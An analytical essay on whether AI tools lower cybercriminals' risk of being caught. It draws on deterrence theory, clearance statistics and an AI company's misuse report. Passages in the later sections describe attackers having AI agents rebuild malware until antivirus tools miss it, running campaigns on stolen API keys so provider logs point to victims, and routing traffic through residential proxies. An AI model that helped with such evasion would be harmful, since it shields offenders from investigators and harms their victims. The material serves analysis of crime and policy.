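# Will AI-assisted attacks weaken the risk of being caught that deters cybercrime?

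## Certainty of detection and the records AI services keep

Deterrence is the prevention of crime through the threat of punishment. Writers on deterrence have long held that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the harshness of the sentence does. Cybercrime here covers both offences against computers (hacking, malicious software, floods of traffic that knock a site offline) and online fraud. It is an awkward case for the theory because the police seldom catch the people who commit it, many of whom now use AI tools.

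Suppose a man with modest technical skills wants to break into a company's network. He asks a chatbot to explain an error message, write a script that tries out passwords and draft an email that will fool the accounts department. Using the chatbot may make him harder to catch, because the email has none of his usual spelling mistakes and he needs no accomplice who might later talk to the police. But the firm that runs the chatbot may have stored every request with his email address and payment card, which could help the police identify him. Some observers expect AI to make attackers harder to catch, while others expect the stored records to make it easier. Others think the police catch too few cybercriminals for either effect to matter much.

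### Certainty, severity and speed

The basic claim goes back to Cesare Beccaria's *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), in which he argued that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to escape, and that seeing crimes go unpunished feeds that hope. He also argued that a punishment need only outweigh the gain from the crime, taking into account how certain the punishment is, and that any further severity is "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical".

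Later researchers took three variables from Beccaria and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction once someone has committed a crime, severity as the weight of that sanction, and speed (often called "celerity") as the time between crime and punishment. Speed is the least studied and is hard to measure. In theory, its effect could go either way, since everyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with. In a 2024 review for policymakers from the research firm NSI, Tom Tyler nonetheless ranks speed above severity, and likelihood above both.

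The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, turned deterrence into a model of choice. A person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and money on something else. Let p be the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and U the person's utility function. The utility he expects is then

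p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Raising p or f lowers this sum, and which lowers it more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine both carry an average loss of $1,000, so someone indifferent to risk treats them alike. A risk-averse person is deterred more by the rare, large fine, and a risk-seeking person by the likelier, smaller one. So if offenders respond more to probability than to punishment, as judges liked to say and as the crime statistics of the 1960s suggested, they must on balance be risk-seeking, at least at the punishments then in force. If they were not, the cheapest policy in Becker's model would be to convict almost nobody and punish those few very heavily, because police and courts cost money.

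Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and narrowed the claim, concluding that studies support the deterrent effect of apprehension but provide little evidence that the stages after it deter. The US National Institute of Justice's summary of his review, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", which is stronger than Nagin's own wording.

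He gives two reasons that do not depend on offenders liking risk. First, arrest itself hurts. Family, friends and employers may turn away from a suspect long before sentencing, and those losses can exceed the official penalties. Second, adding years to an already long sentence seems to deter little or no additional crime. In Florida, for example, offending did not drop measurably at 18, when adult courts and their heavier penalties take over. Certainty still needs a consequence that is unpleasant enough to deter, even if it is small. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail made people pay.

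Much of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime comes from studies of visible police. In *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, Nagin, Solow and Lum distinguish between police acting as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime from starting, and police acting as investigators, who arrive afterwards. They find good evidence that sentinels deter crime, but only a few suggestive studies on the deterrent effect of arrests. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force during the Second World War, street robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. Cybercrime resembles fraud in this respect, and stored chatbot records mostly help investigators.

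The same article contains a decision rule that is useful for sorting out what AI might change. An offender goes ahead with a target if

G − p × s × S − C > K

Here G is the gain he expects, p the probability of apprehension, s the probability of a sanction once he is apprehended, S the total cost of that sanction to him, C all costs unrelated to sanctions, and K the minimum profit he will accept. Under this rule, the highest risk of apprehension he will accept is (G − C − K) / (s × S). With invented figures of $20,000 for G, $5,000 each for C and K, 50% for s and $200,000 for S, he accepts any risk under 10%. If a chatbot saves him work and C falls to $2,000, he accepts any risk under 13%. Cybercrime can therefore grow with AI even if the chance of getting caught does not change, so a rise in attacks does not prove that deterrence has weakened.

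### Actual risk, perceived risk and partial deterrence

Certainty of detection is the probability that investigators identify an offender and that the offender then faces consequences. Perceived risk is the offender's estimate of that probability. Offenders act on this estimate, so police work can deter them only to the extent that they hear about it.

How closely perceived punishment risk matches actual risk is uncertain. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (Apel, 2022), a research review, concluded that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but do notice changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them personally. *Reassessing the Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2022) compared the ranking of actual punishment risks with people's perceived ranking and found that the two did not correspond.

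Offenders tend to raise their estimate of the risk of arrest after being arrested. They tend to lower it after committing a crime without being arrested, according to an earlier review also titled *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*. A changed estimate does not necessarily change behaviour. In one American survey that Nagin describes, young men estimated their chance of being jailed for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of adult criminal responsibility, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

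Deterrence can be absolute, meaning that a person does not offend at all, or restrictive, meaning that they offend less often, for a shorter time or with less damage. *Deterrence*, a textbook chapter from Open Oregon, calls the second kind marginal deterrence and illustrates it with a driver who sees a patrol car and slows from 70 to 58 miles an hour, perhaps still over the limit. Online, an intruder might leave a network after an hour instead of a week, or attack five firms instead of fifty. A count of offenders would not capture this effect, yet the legal scholars Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, report that many researchers expect online deterrence to work mostly by limiting the scope and severity of attacks.

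### From offence to conviction

A case can drop out at any step between an offence and its punishment. A victim has to notice the crime and report it, the police have to record it, investigators have to identify a suspect, prosecutors have to bring a charge and a court has to convict. The probability of each step is conditional on the case having passed the one before. The certainty of punishment is the product of these probabilities, as Nagin and colleagues describe for the steps from apprehension to sanction. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

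| Step | Chance, given the step before | Share of all offences still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The victim reports the offence | 20% | 20% |
| The police record it | 80% | 16% |
| Investigators identify a suspect | 10% | 1.6% |
| Prosecutors charge the suspect | 50% | 0.8% |
| A court convicts | 80% | 0.64% |

Between six and seven offences in a thousand end in a conviction, even though no single step looks hopeless. Improving some steps would raise convictions much more than improving others. Doubling investigators' success rate from 10% to 20% would double convictions, while convicting every defendant would raise them by only a quarter. Even with perfect identification, no more than 6.4% of offences would end in a conviction, because 84% never reached a police record. The clearance rate, the share of recorded offences that police count as solved, also leaves out these unreported offences.

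The steps also differ in how much they deter. Nagin points out that a one per cent rise in the probability of apprehension may deter quite differently from the same rise in the probability of prison after conviction. The early steps may deter more, given his point about the social consequences of arrest.

Cybercrime suspects can be hard to charge even after investigators identify them, because they may live in another country. Do and Selvadurai cite an online scam centre in Cambodia whose operators the Vietnamese police could not arrest because the two countries had no legal assistance agreement. The police had to wait until the suspects returned to Vietnam.

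AI companies' records might help to identify or convict a suspect. A company might also start a case itself by making a referral, a report to the police on its own initiative, so the case would not have to wait for a victim to come forward.

### Risk over a series of offences

Few cybercriminals stop at one attack, so the risk that matters to them builds up. If the chance of getting caught is p for each offence, the chance of escaping is 1 − p. If the offences are independent of each other, the chance of escaping n times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of getting caught at least once is

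1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk of being caught is 1% per offence, an offender who commits 50 offences has about a 39% chance of being caught at least once (the chance of escaping every time is 0.99^50, or about 0.605). The chance of being caught passes one half at the 69th offence. A risk that looks negligible for a single offence is therefore considerable over a career, which gives a careful offender a reason to commit fewer offences.

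The formula also shows how two effects of AI could cancel out. Suppose the tools halve the risk per offence to 0.5%. The cumulative risk over 50 offences then falls to about 22%. If the tools also let the offender attack 100 targets instead of 50, it rises back to 39%. Whether AI makes a career in cybercrime safer therefore depends on whether offenders use the time it saves to attack more targets.

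An offender may feel safer with each crime he gets away with, even as his cumulative risk of arrest grows. Research on perceptions of risk indicates that escaping arrest lowers perceived risk. If the chance of arrest is 1% per offence, about 60% of offenders reach their fiftieth crime without being arrested.

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false. *How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest?* (Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers, 2012) used DNA from crime scenes in the Netherlands to compare serial offenders whom the police had identified with others who were still unknown. The probability of arrest rose as an offender committed more crimes, and it was lower for offenders who specialised. *Reizende criminelen langer uit handen van de politie* (Bernasco and Lammers, 2013), an article in Dutch for general readers, added that offenders who spread their crimes over many places stayed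 free longer than those with a small territory. These crimes left DNA behind, so the results apply to hacking only by analogy.

Differences in risk between offenders affect how many are eventually arrested, even if each offender's risk stays constant. Suppose half of a group run a 2% risk of arrest per offence and the other half run none. The average risk is 1%, but after 50 offences each, about 32% of the group have been arrested, compared with 39% if everyone ran a 1% risk. The higher arrest rate in the first half does not make up for the lack of arrests in the second.

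The chances of detecting one person's offences may also be linked. If he used a single chatbot account for all 50, detectives may solve either the whole series or none of it, depending on whether they connect the account to him. In the extreme case where all 50 depend on that one connection, and it has a 1% chance of coming to light, the cumulative risk is also 1%, and the formula would overstate it almost fortyfold. Reusing an account can also raise the risk, because each new offence gives investigators another chance to make the connection. The effect of stored records therefore depends heavily on whether an offender keeps the same account and how long the company keeps the data.

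### Hosted models, open-weight models and provider logs

People mainly reach AI models through web chat services and programming interfaces, or by training or adapting models locally. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) mentions both routes in describing how access has widened. A hosted model runs on the servers of a provider, a company that sells or gives access to it, so everything the user types passes through those servers. The provider log is the record the provider stores of this use. It can include content, meaning the prompts and answers, and non-content data such as account details, payments and the network addresses from which the user connected. Content can show investigators what someone was trying to do, while non-content data can help identify the person. Police can obtain either through legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order or warrant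 that obliges the provider to hand data over.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machine. Running a model this way leaves no provider log, and no company is in a position to make a referral. Some users instead rent access from a firm that runs the model on its servers, and that firm may keep a log like any other provider. Even running the model privately removes only the traces a provider would have held. Connecting to the victim's network and paying stolen money into an account still leave traces.

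## The view that too few cybercriminals are caught for AI to matter much

The traces hackers leave seldom lead to a charge. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales recorded 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking and malicious software. They closed 61 of them, about one in 900, with a charge or a summons to court, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. If the risk is already this low, AI can do little to reduce it, however well it hides attackers.

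In the decision rule of Nagin and colleagues, an offender subtracts the expected cost of punishment from his gain. Suppose the sanction would cost him $200,000 and an arrest has a 50% chance of leading to it. A 10% risk of arrest costs him $10,000 per attack on average, while a 0.3% risk costs him $300. An AI tool that halves the 0.3% risk saves him $150. If the same tool cuts the cost of preparing the attack from $5,000 to $2,000, it saves him $3,000, twenty times as much. On this view, AI may well increase cybercrime by making attacks cheaper, but hardly at all by lowering the risk of punishment.

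A 0.3% risk, however, can fall by at most 0.3 percentage points, while a tenfold rise would bring the expected cost to $3,000. The low risk is therefore a good reason to doubt that better hiding will weaken deterrence much, but stored chatbot records might still matter by raising the risk.

The premise comes mainly from Third Way, a Washington think tank. In 2018 Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, in *To Catch a Hacker*, described a "stunning cyber enforcement gap" and estimated that fewer than 1% of malicious incidents led to any action against the attacker. Dixon (2019) repeated the phrase in *Fighting cybercrime*, written for the World Economic Forum. Auburn University's *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* adds that attacks are cheap because the technology they target is full of vulnerabilities. Eoyang and Dixon wrote before chatbots were in common use, so applying their argument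 to AI is an inference. *To Catch a Hacker* does mention machine learning, but as a way for attackers to research their targets faster, which fits the idea that AI mainly lowers costs.

### The American estimate of 2018

The Third Way estimate divides arrests by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. No public database counted cybercrime arrests across the country, so Eoyang and colleagues added 581 hacking arrests by state and local police, 251 arrests by the Secret Service, and an assumed 49 to 105 by the FBI, the range of its two previous years. They give the total as 871 to 927 (the three counts add up to ten more) and the rate as 0.31%. They then assumed that only one victim in six reports the crime, which lowered the rate to 0.05%, or one arrest for every 2,000 offences.

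This compares arrests, mostly for hacking, with complaints about every sort of internet crime. The team estimates that up to 193,700 of the complaints could credibly count as breaches or attempted breaches, and the rate is still below 0.5% using only those complaints. The state and local arrests came from only 6,849 agencies, so the true number was probably higher. If it was three times as high, the rate would be about 0.7%. The gaps in the data therefore don't change the order of magnitude. The 0.05% figure is less certain because it relies on an FBI estimate of how often fraud victims go to the police, and hacking victims may behave differently.

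The number was an estimate of arrests in 2016, but later writers have changed what it means. Dixon presents it as the chance of a successful investigation and prosecution, and Auburn University presents it as the share of cybercrimes cleared in 2018. Third Way's *Where Are We Now?* restated it during the pandemic as three arrests for every 1,000 reported incidents, and Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* acknowledged that the underlying data is incomplete. Because the estimate describes the United States a decade ago, it can serve as a baseline but is not evidence of what AI has done since.

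### Official figures from five countries

Official statistics show a wider spread. The German figures below come from *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*, the annual report of the federal criminal police (BKA). The Japanese figures are the government's, as reported in MLex's *Japan reports 34% jump in data breaches in 2025* (2026). For Scotland, the table uses crimes of dishonesty, which include housebreaking and shoplifting, because the chapter on clear-up rates in the Scottish Government's *Recorded Crime in Scotland, 2024-25* does not list cybercrime separately.

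| Place, period and offence | Offences | Solved | Share | What counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, year to March 2025, computer misuse | 55,576 | 61 | 0.11% | Charge or summons |
| England and Wales, year to March 2025, fraud | 1,225,778 | 5,530 | 0.45% | Charge or summons |
| Germany, 2025, cybercrime committed in Germany | 126,034 | about 39,600 | 31.4% | Police know the identity of at least one suspect |
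| Germany, 2025, cybercrime from abroad or an unknown place | 207,888 | about 4,200 | 2.0% | Police know the identity of at least one suspect |
| Japan, 2025, unauthorised access | 7,190 | 248 | 3.4% | Suspects arrested (people, set against cases) |
| United States, 2016, internet crime complaints | 298,728 | 871 to 927 | 0.3% | Arrests (Third Way's estimate) |
| Scotland, 2024–25, all crimes of dishonesty | rate only | rate only | 35.1% | Enough evidence to consider prosecution |

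Different definitions explain part of the spread. The German police count a case as solved once they know who at least one suspect is, even if nobody is ever charged. By that test, the rate for England and Wales in the year to March 2025 would be 1.9% instead of 0.11%, because a suspect was known in about 1,040 of the computer misuse cases that police closed. Police closed 916 of those for evidential difficulties, often because the victim did not support further action. That is fifteen for every case that ended in a charge. Identifying people is therefore not the only obstacle, and better evidence against known suspects might raise the charge rate as much as new leads would.

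The English figure is also probably too low. The Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data, and the outcomes it recorded for computer misuse fell from 2,851 to 897, which accounts for about three-quarters of the national fall. A year earlier, police brought charges in 147 of 40,832 offences, or 0.36%. No newer count exists because the police suspended the supply of fraud and cybercrime data while they replaced their reporting centre, Action Fraud, in December 2025 (Home Office, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*, 2026).

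Germany's domestic rate of 31.4% has the opposite problem, because it leaves out many of the hardest cases. The police file a cybercrime under "abroad" when they know the offender was in another country or when they don't know where the offender was, and the BKA says the second is far more common. heise online's *Crime statistics* made the same point about the 2024 figures, when the headline was that police had solved just under a third. Domestic and "abroad" cases together come to roughly 43,700 solved out of 333,922, or 13.1%.

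Countries also differ in what they call cybercrime. The German total includes sabotage but also computer fraud, such as ordering goods with someone else's data. That may raise the clearance rate, since a person who orders goods has to collect them somewhere. Austria's total for 2025 is 63,459 if it covers online fraud, extortion and child abuse, but 21,988 for cybercrime in the narrow sense, according to the Austrian Interior Ministry. In England and Wales, two bodies that collect reports from banks and other firms supplied three-quarters of the recorded frauds. If the 5,530 charges all concerned frauds that victims had reported to Action Fraud themselves, the rate for those frauds would be 1.8%, four times the rate in the table.

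One investigation can also clear many cases. British analysts group offences that seem to have the same perpetrator and send them to a local force as a package, which may hold hundreds. The number of frauds sent to the Metropolitan Police rose from 4,834 to 27,832 in a year, largely because of one very large case. If that case ends in convictions, the national rate will jump, though only a handful of people may have gone to court. Japan's figures can instead understate how many cases are solved, because they compare the number of people arrested with the number of cases, and each person may have committed dozens of offences.

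Japan's National Police Agency also reports a much larger figure, 15,108 cybercrime cases cleared by police in 2025. This counts any offence for which a computer network was an essential tool, including 2,868 cases under a law against moving criminal proceeds. The agency gives no matching total of recorded offences, so the figure doesn't show how likely police were to catch an offender.

### Cybercrime beside burglary and robbery

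Police in England and Wales brought charges in 4.7% of residential burglaries recorded in the year to March 2025, about forty times the share for computer misuse. They brought charges in 7.5% of robberies that year and 10.5% the year after. Eoyang and colleagues note that police in the United States cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in 2016, compared with their own figure of 0.3% for cybercrime.

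Punishment for burglary is far from certain too. Police closed 73% of English residential burglaries and 84% of vehicle crimes without identifying a suspect. Scotland's clear-up rate for housebreaking was 32.0%, nearly seven times the English charge rate for burglary, but some of that gap must come from Scotland's looser test for a clear-up.

Police have advantages in investigating shoplifting that they lack in cybercrime. The charge rate for shoplifting was 18.5%, which the Home Office attributes to cameras in shops and to staff detaining thieves on the premises. It says online fraud is often anonymous and frequently committed by gangs working from overseas. Analysts pass a report to a local force only if it contains a viable lead. In the year to March 2025 they passed on 2,202 computer misuse offences, 4% of the total, so detectives never investigated the rest.

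*Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Forbes Solicitors, which found that fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88% over five years while cyber and economic crime staff grew by 31%. There are now about 448 offences for each full-time member of staff. If a team can investigate only a fixed number of cases, doubling the number of attacks halves each attacker's risk of being caught, even if every attack is as traceable as before. AI could therefore lower that risk just by raising the number of attacks. Defenders of the view would answer that few offenders would notice if the 0.11% were halved.

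Changes in clearance rates so far are too small and too mixed to credit to AI. In Saxony, police solved 54.8% of recorded cybercrimes in 2021 and 35.7% in 2025, according to the Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*. Cases rose by a third over that period, and the number solved fell by 14%. But the steepest drop, of more than seven points, came between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022. Austria's clearance rate fell slightly in 2025 (Bundeskriminalamt Österreich, 2026), while Germany's domestic rate held steady from 2024 to 2025.

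### Germany from offence to suspect

A clearance rate covers only crimes that police know about, so it overstates the risk of being caught when victims don't report. In a survey by Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, only a quarter of cybercrime victims filed a police report. Most dealt with it privately, and more than half of all respondents did not know whom to turn to in an emergency.

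Combining that survey with the police figures gives a rough estimate of how often an offence in Germany leads to a known suspect. Victims report 250 of every 1,000 offences. If these divide as the recorded cases do, 94 count as domestic and 156 as coming from abroad or from an unknown place. The police identify a suspect in about 30 of the 94 and in 3 of the 156. Those 33 cases are about 3.3% of all offences, a quarter of the combined clearance rate and a tenth of the domestic rate that makes the headlines.

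Some of those suspects will never face a court. In England and Wales, roughly 1,040 computer misuse cases with a known suspect led to 61 charges. If the same proportion of such cases led to charges in Germany, two offences in 1,000 would end in a charge. German prosecutors work under different rules, so this only indicates how low the rate could be.

The reporting step is the weakest part of the calculation. Bitkom asked people whether they had reported a crime, which is not the same as the share of offences reported, and its respondents probably define cybercrime more broadly than the law does. Companies may report more or less often than private people. The BKA says only that, according to studies, unreported crime is far more extensive in this field than on average.

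In Japan, too, the official denominator seems to leave out many intrusions. The police recorded 7,190 cases of unauthorised access of all kinds in 2025, but financial regulators cited by the National Police Agency reported 17,668 intrusions into securities accounts alone that year. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because one police case can cover several accounts.

Unreported crime also makes clearance rates an unreliable measure of changes in offenders' risk of being caught. If an easier reporting service led German victims to report half of all offences instead of a quarter, and the police solved no more cases than before, the clearance rate would halve while the real risk to offenders stayed the same. Conversely, if AI-written scams were so convincing that more victims never noticed them, the real risk would fall but the clearance rate might not change.

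### Offenders with more to lose

The main objection to this view is that few offenders face the average risk of being caught. In Germany, the police are sixteen times as likely to solve a recorded cybercrime if they place it inside the country as if they do not. Part of that gap arises because the police often find out where a suspect was by identifying him. But a suspect in Germany is also easier to arrest, and the BKA notes that legal hurdles and poor cooperation abroad can stop an investigation that has promising leads.

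Some people who attract attention are also easier to catch. German police solved about a quarter of the 93 recorded cases of running a criminal marketplace online in 2025, double the rate of the year before, though with so few cases a couple of investigations can change the rate substantially. In Japan, a wave of intrusions into brokerage accounts peaked between March and May 2025. In November, police arrested a man and others whom they accuse of using hijacked accounts to push up the price of shares he owned. A few arrests barely change the clearance rate for 17,668 intrusions, but the man's own risk of being caught was clearly higher than one in thousands.

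Amateurs who attack targets in their own country get caught too. In early 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 for breaking into a phone company's system and obtaining mobile subscriptions to resell. The boys, who had also misused generative AI, committed the offences between May and August 2024.

An offender's risk of being identified grows with each offence. On the rough German figures, an offender abroad has about a 0.5% chance of being identified for each offence, which rises to 22% over 50 independent offences. An offender inside Germany, at nearly 8% per offence, would have a more than even chance of being identified within nine. The domestic figure is too high for the reason already given, and real offences are not independent, but neither cumulative risk is close to zero. British analysts also often link offences into packages, so a lead in one case can expose the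 person behind the rest.

These offenders do face a risk of being caught that AI could reduce. If a tool let someone in Germany pass for an attacker of unknown origin, and clearance rates measured his true risk, that risk would fall from 31% per recorded offence to 2%, a far larger drop than any offender abroad could gain. Whether the view holds therefore depends on how much AI adds to existing hiding methods, which are cheap. In at least 1,918 of the 4,369 fraudulent online bank transfers that Japanese police counted in 2024, the attackers routed their traffic through "residential proxies", internet-connected devices in ordinary homes that relay it without their owners' knowledge. The victim's server logs the household's address instead of the attacker's. This method requires no AI, and the National Police Agency calls it a serious obstacle to investigation.

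A second objection is that deterrence depends on the risk offenders perceive, which may be higher than the real one. Eoyang and colleagues thought it "safe to assume" that the people behind SamSam, a ransomware campaign that hit Atlanta and several hospitals, believed they would never be caught. They based this guess on arrest figures, not on evidence from offenders. Someone who has never seen those figures may put his risk of arrest at 5% when it is really 0.1%. With the same $200,000 sanction and 50% chance of punishment after arrest, he would expect each attack to cost him $5,000 in punishment. If a chatbot's help persuades him that the risk is only 1%, that expected cost falls to $1,000, and deterrence weakens even though the police catch as many people as before.

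## The view that AI makes attackers harder to catch

Hiding online was already easy before chatbots, so AI makes attackers harder to catch only if it removes clues that older methods left behind. Those who think it does argue that AI can disguise attackers' skill and style, rebuild their tools, replace their accomplices, run on someone else's account, and overwhelm investigators with cases.

In *The Structural Dilemma of AI-Driven Cybercrime*, Liu and Xu argue that AI makes successful prosecution less likely by lengthening the gap between an act and its harm, obscuring how the harm came about, and spreading responsibility over developers, platforms and users. They offer no data, and they concede that traditional methods sometimes still work. Most of their argument concerns proving guilt, especially the guilt of a developer whose tool someone else misuses. It has little force in the case of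 a man who picks a company and tells an AI agent to break in, because his intent is plain once the police find him. His risk of punishment depends mainly on whether AI keeps the police from finding him.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, describes misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they probably overstate what an average attacker can do. The report also leaves out any attackers Anthropic didn't notice, so it may make hiding look harder than it is.

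### Skill and style as clues

An elaborate attack used to suggest that a state or an experienced crew was behind it. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It compares a lone political activist, a loose group of criminals who steal data for money and a Russian espionage operation. All three ran campaigns against many victims at once, which would previously have taken teams of skilled people. Anthropic concludes that states and small criminal groups now differ mainly in what they want. If AI raises the number of people who could have carried out an attack from 500 to 50,000, investigators who go by the quality of the attack alone have a hundred times as many suspects.

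AI can disguise writing style too, although the report's clearest example is propaganda, not cybercrime. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write news for a local radio station and told it to remove the formatting habits that give away AI-written text. The output looked like a local journalist's work. Anthropic still found the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa and had independently confirmed who was involved.

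Skill and style help investigators guess what kind of attacker they face, but identifying a person usually takes other evidence. Anthropic tied the Russian espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, because of its methods and targets, and also learned one operator's online handle. In a Chinese case, it identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was being interviewed for a job in offensive hacking. Both groups had automated much of their work.

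AI can also give people skill without giving them caution. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator whom it suspects of being an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The operator ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys left in the code. But the operator also exposed a server's network address, several access tokens for Telegram bots and a relay server with its login details written into the code, and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network. Anthropic linked three aliases to the operator. Another affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. Such payments need a recipient, whom investigators could try to trace.

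An attacker's voice can also be a clue. In February 2026 a ShinyHunters member phoned an employee of Odido, the largest Dutch mobile operator, and tricked them into logging in on a fake site. Dutch police later broadcast a recording of the call and asked the public to identify the caller, according to *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (Krebs, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone recognised the voice.

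### Tools that change faster than defenders can recognise them

Security software often recognises malicious programs by known features. Detection can alert the victim to the intrusion, and it lets investigators link attacks that used the same program. Writing a replacement used to take time, so each detection slowed the attacker down.

In the Russian espionage case, AI sharply reduced the work the attackers had to do to evade detection. According to Anthropic, the operators had AI agents check whether security products could detect their programs. If one could, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until none could. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, chiefly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data.

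AI also gives victims less time to notice an attack. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that reviews unusual logins once a day would have found out after the theft.

If victims notice fewer attacks, police have fewer cases to investigate, and attackers' changing tools leave less evidence connecting those cases. Suppose victims now notice and report 20% of attacks, and rebuilt tools cut that to 15%. The shares of attacks that lead to arrest and conviction would then also fall by a quarter, even if detectives worked as well as before.

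Anthropic says only that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". Defenders can look for unusual behaviour as well as known programs, and none of the attacks in the report depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers still used stolen passwords, deceptive emails and flaws that the victims had not patched. Changing the program also left other activity visible. Microsoft published an account of one of the Russian group's delivery methods in July 2026, and Anthropic could watch the rebuilding because the agents doing it ran on its own service.

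The case is also a poor guide to how the risk of arrest deters ordinary criminals, because a spy who works for his government from its own territory faces almost no such risk, however often he reuses a program. The technique would matter more to a thief who lives where police can arrest him, and Anthropic expects methods to spread from states to criminals.

### Fewer accomplices to inform

Working in a group makes criminals easier to catch. A member may talk after an arrest or boast, and an undercover officer may pose as a recruit. If one person with AI agents can do the work of six people, the police lose those leads. Suppose an attacker has five partners, each with an independent 10% chance of leading the police to him. The probability that at least one does so is 41%. With one partner it is 10%, and with none it is zero.

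Anthropic describes a case close to this extreme. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The attacker tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. One political campaign platform lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic says that, working alone, the attacker also built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data, and published it so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

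The activist had political aims, however, and did not need to turn the stolen data into money. A thief usually does, so even if AI has replaced the programmer on his team, he still has to deal with buyers, resellers or people who move the proceeds, any of whom could inform on him. The data thieves in Anthropic's report sold stolen goods through Telegram and traded stolen access through brokers.

ShinyHunters also shows that accomplices can still be a serious risk to a group whose suspected affiliates use AI heavily. According to FBI sources cited by Reuters and reported by Greig (2026) in *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*, Jordanian authorities arrested a teenager alleged to be a member in late September 2026, and he is now helping the FBI locate others. Krebs had identified him in November 2025 by tracing a username and several hacker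 profiles back to him. The FBI has also publicly called on members to come forward, and the title of Arghire (2026), *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*, indicates that the group responded with defiance.

### Stolen accounts and misleading logs

A provider log helps investigators most when the account belongs to the person who used it. Many business customers reach AI models through an API key, a long password that lets their software use the service and bills them for it. If an attacker steals the key, the log contains the victim's account details and payment data. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and "cover", because the provider attributes the activity to the key's owner.

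In the ShinyHunters cases, one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The activist who attacked political parties ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. A group that stole from hotel booking and financial platforms automatically switched to a victim's keys once it had them.

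Accounts that attackers set up themselves can also mislead investigators. The group that attacked booking platforms used bots to get past the identity checks of online exchanges and marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later. It also lured people into completing a genuine identity check, then took over the verified session. Records from such accounts could lead detectives to an innocent person, which would waste police time and might harm that person.

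But a stolen key makes the log wrong only about who is paying. The provider may still have the requests, their times and the network addresses they came from. During the weeks when attackers were using the stolen key, the French-speaking affiliate also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards. Working on a personal project alongside attacks can connect the two, no matter who is paying. Anthropic described the activist's campaign in detail and published network addresses the attacker had used, even though the whole campaign ran on other people's keys.

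Whether such traces lead to the attacker depends on how well he hid his connection. A stolen key gives him little cover if he connects from home. If he also routes his traffic through strangers' devices, the log has no obvious link to him, so stolen keys most protect attackers who were already careful.

Buying stolen access is also risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their login details. A criminal who buys from such a dealer may avoid opening an account in his own name, but he gives his requests and possibly his passwords to other criminals, whom the police may later arrest.

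### More attacks for the same number of investigators

Growing caseloads could lower the risk of arrest even if AI didn't help attackers hide. Suppose criminals carry out 100,000 attacks a year and police make 1,000 arrests, each for one attack. If attacks double and arrests stay level, the risk of arrest per attack falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the risk for someone who carries out 50 attacks falls from 39% to 22%.

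But an offender who also doubles his own attacks faces about the same overall risk of arrest as he did originally. The table extends both cases to larger increases in attacks, holding arrests at 1,000 and again treating the risks as independent.

| Attacks per year | Risk per attack | Offender who still commits 50 attacks | Offender whose attacks grow at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 39% | 39% (50 attacks) |
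| 200,000 | 0.5% | 22% | 39% (100 attacks) |
| 500,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 39% (250 attacks) |
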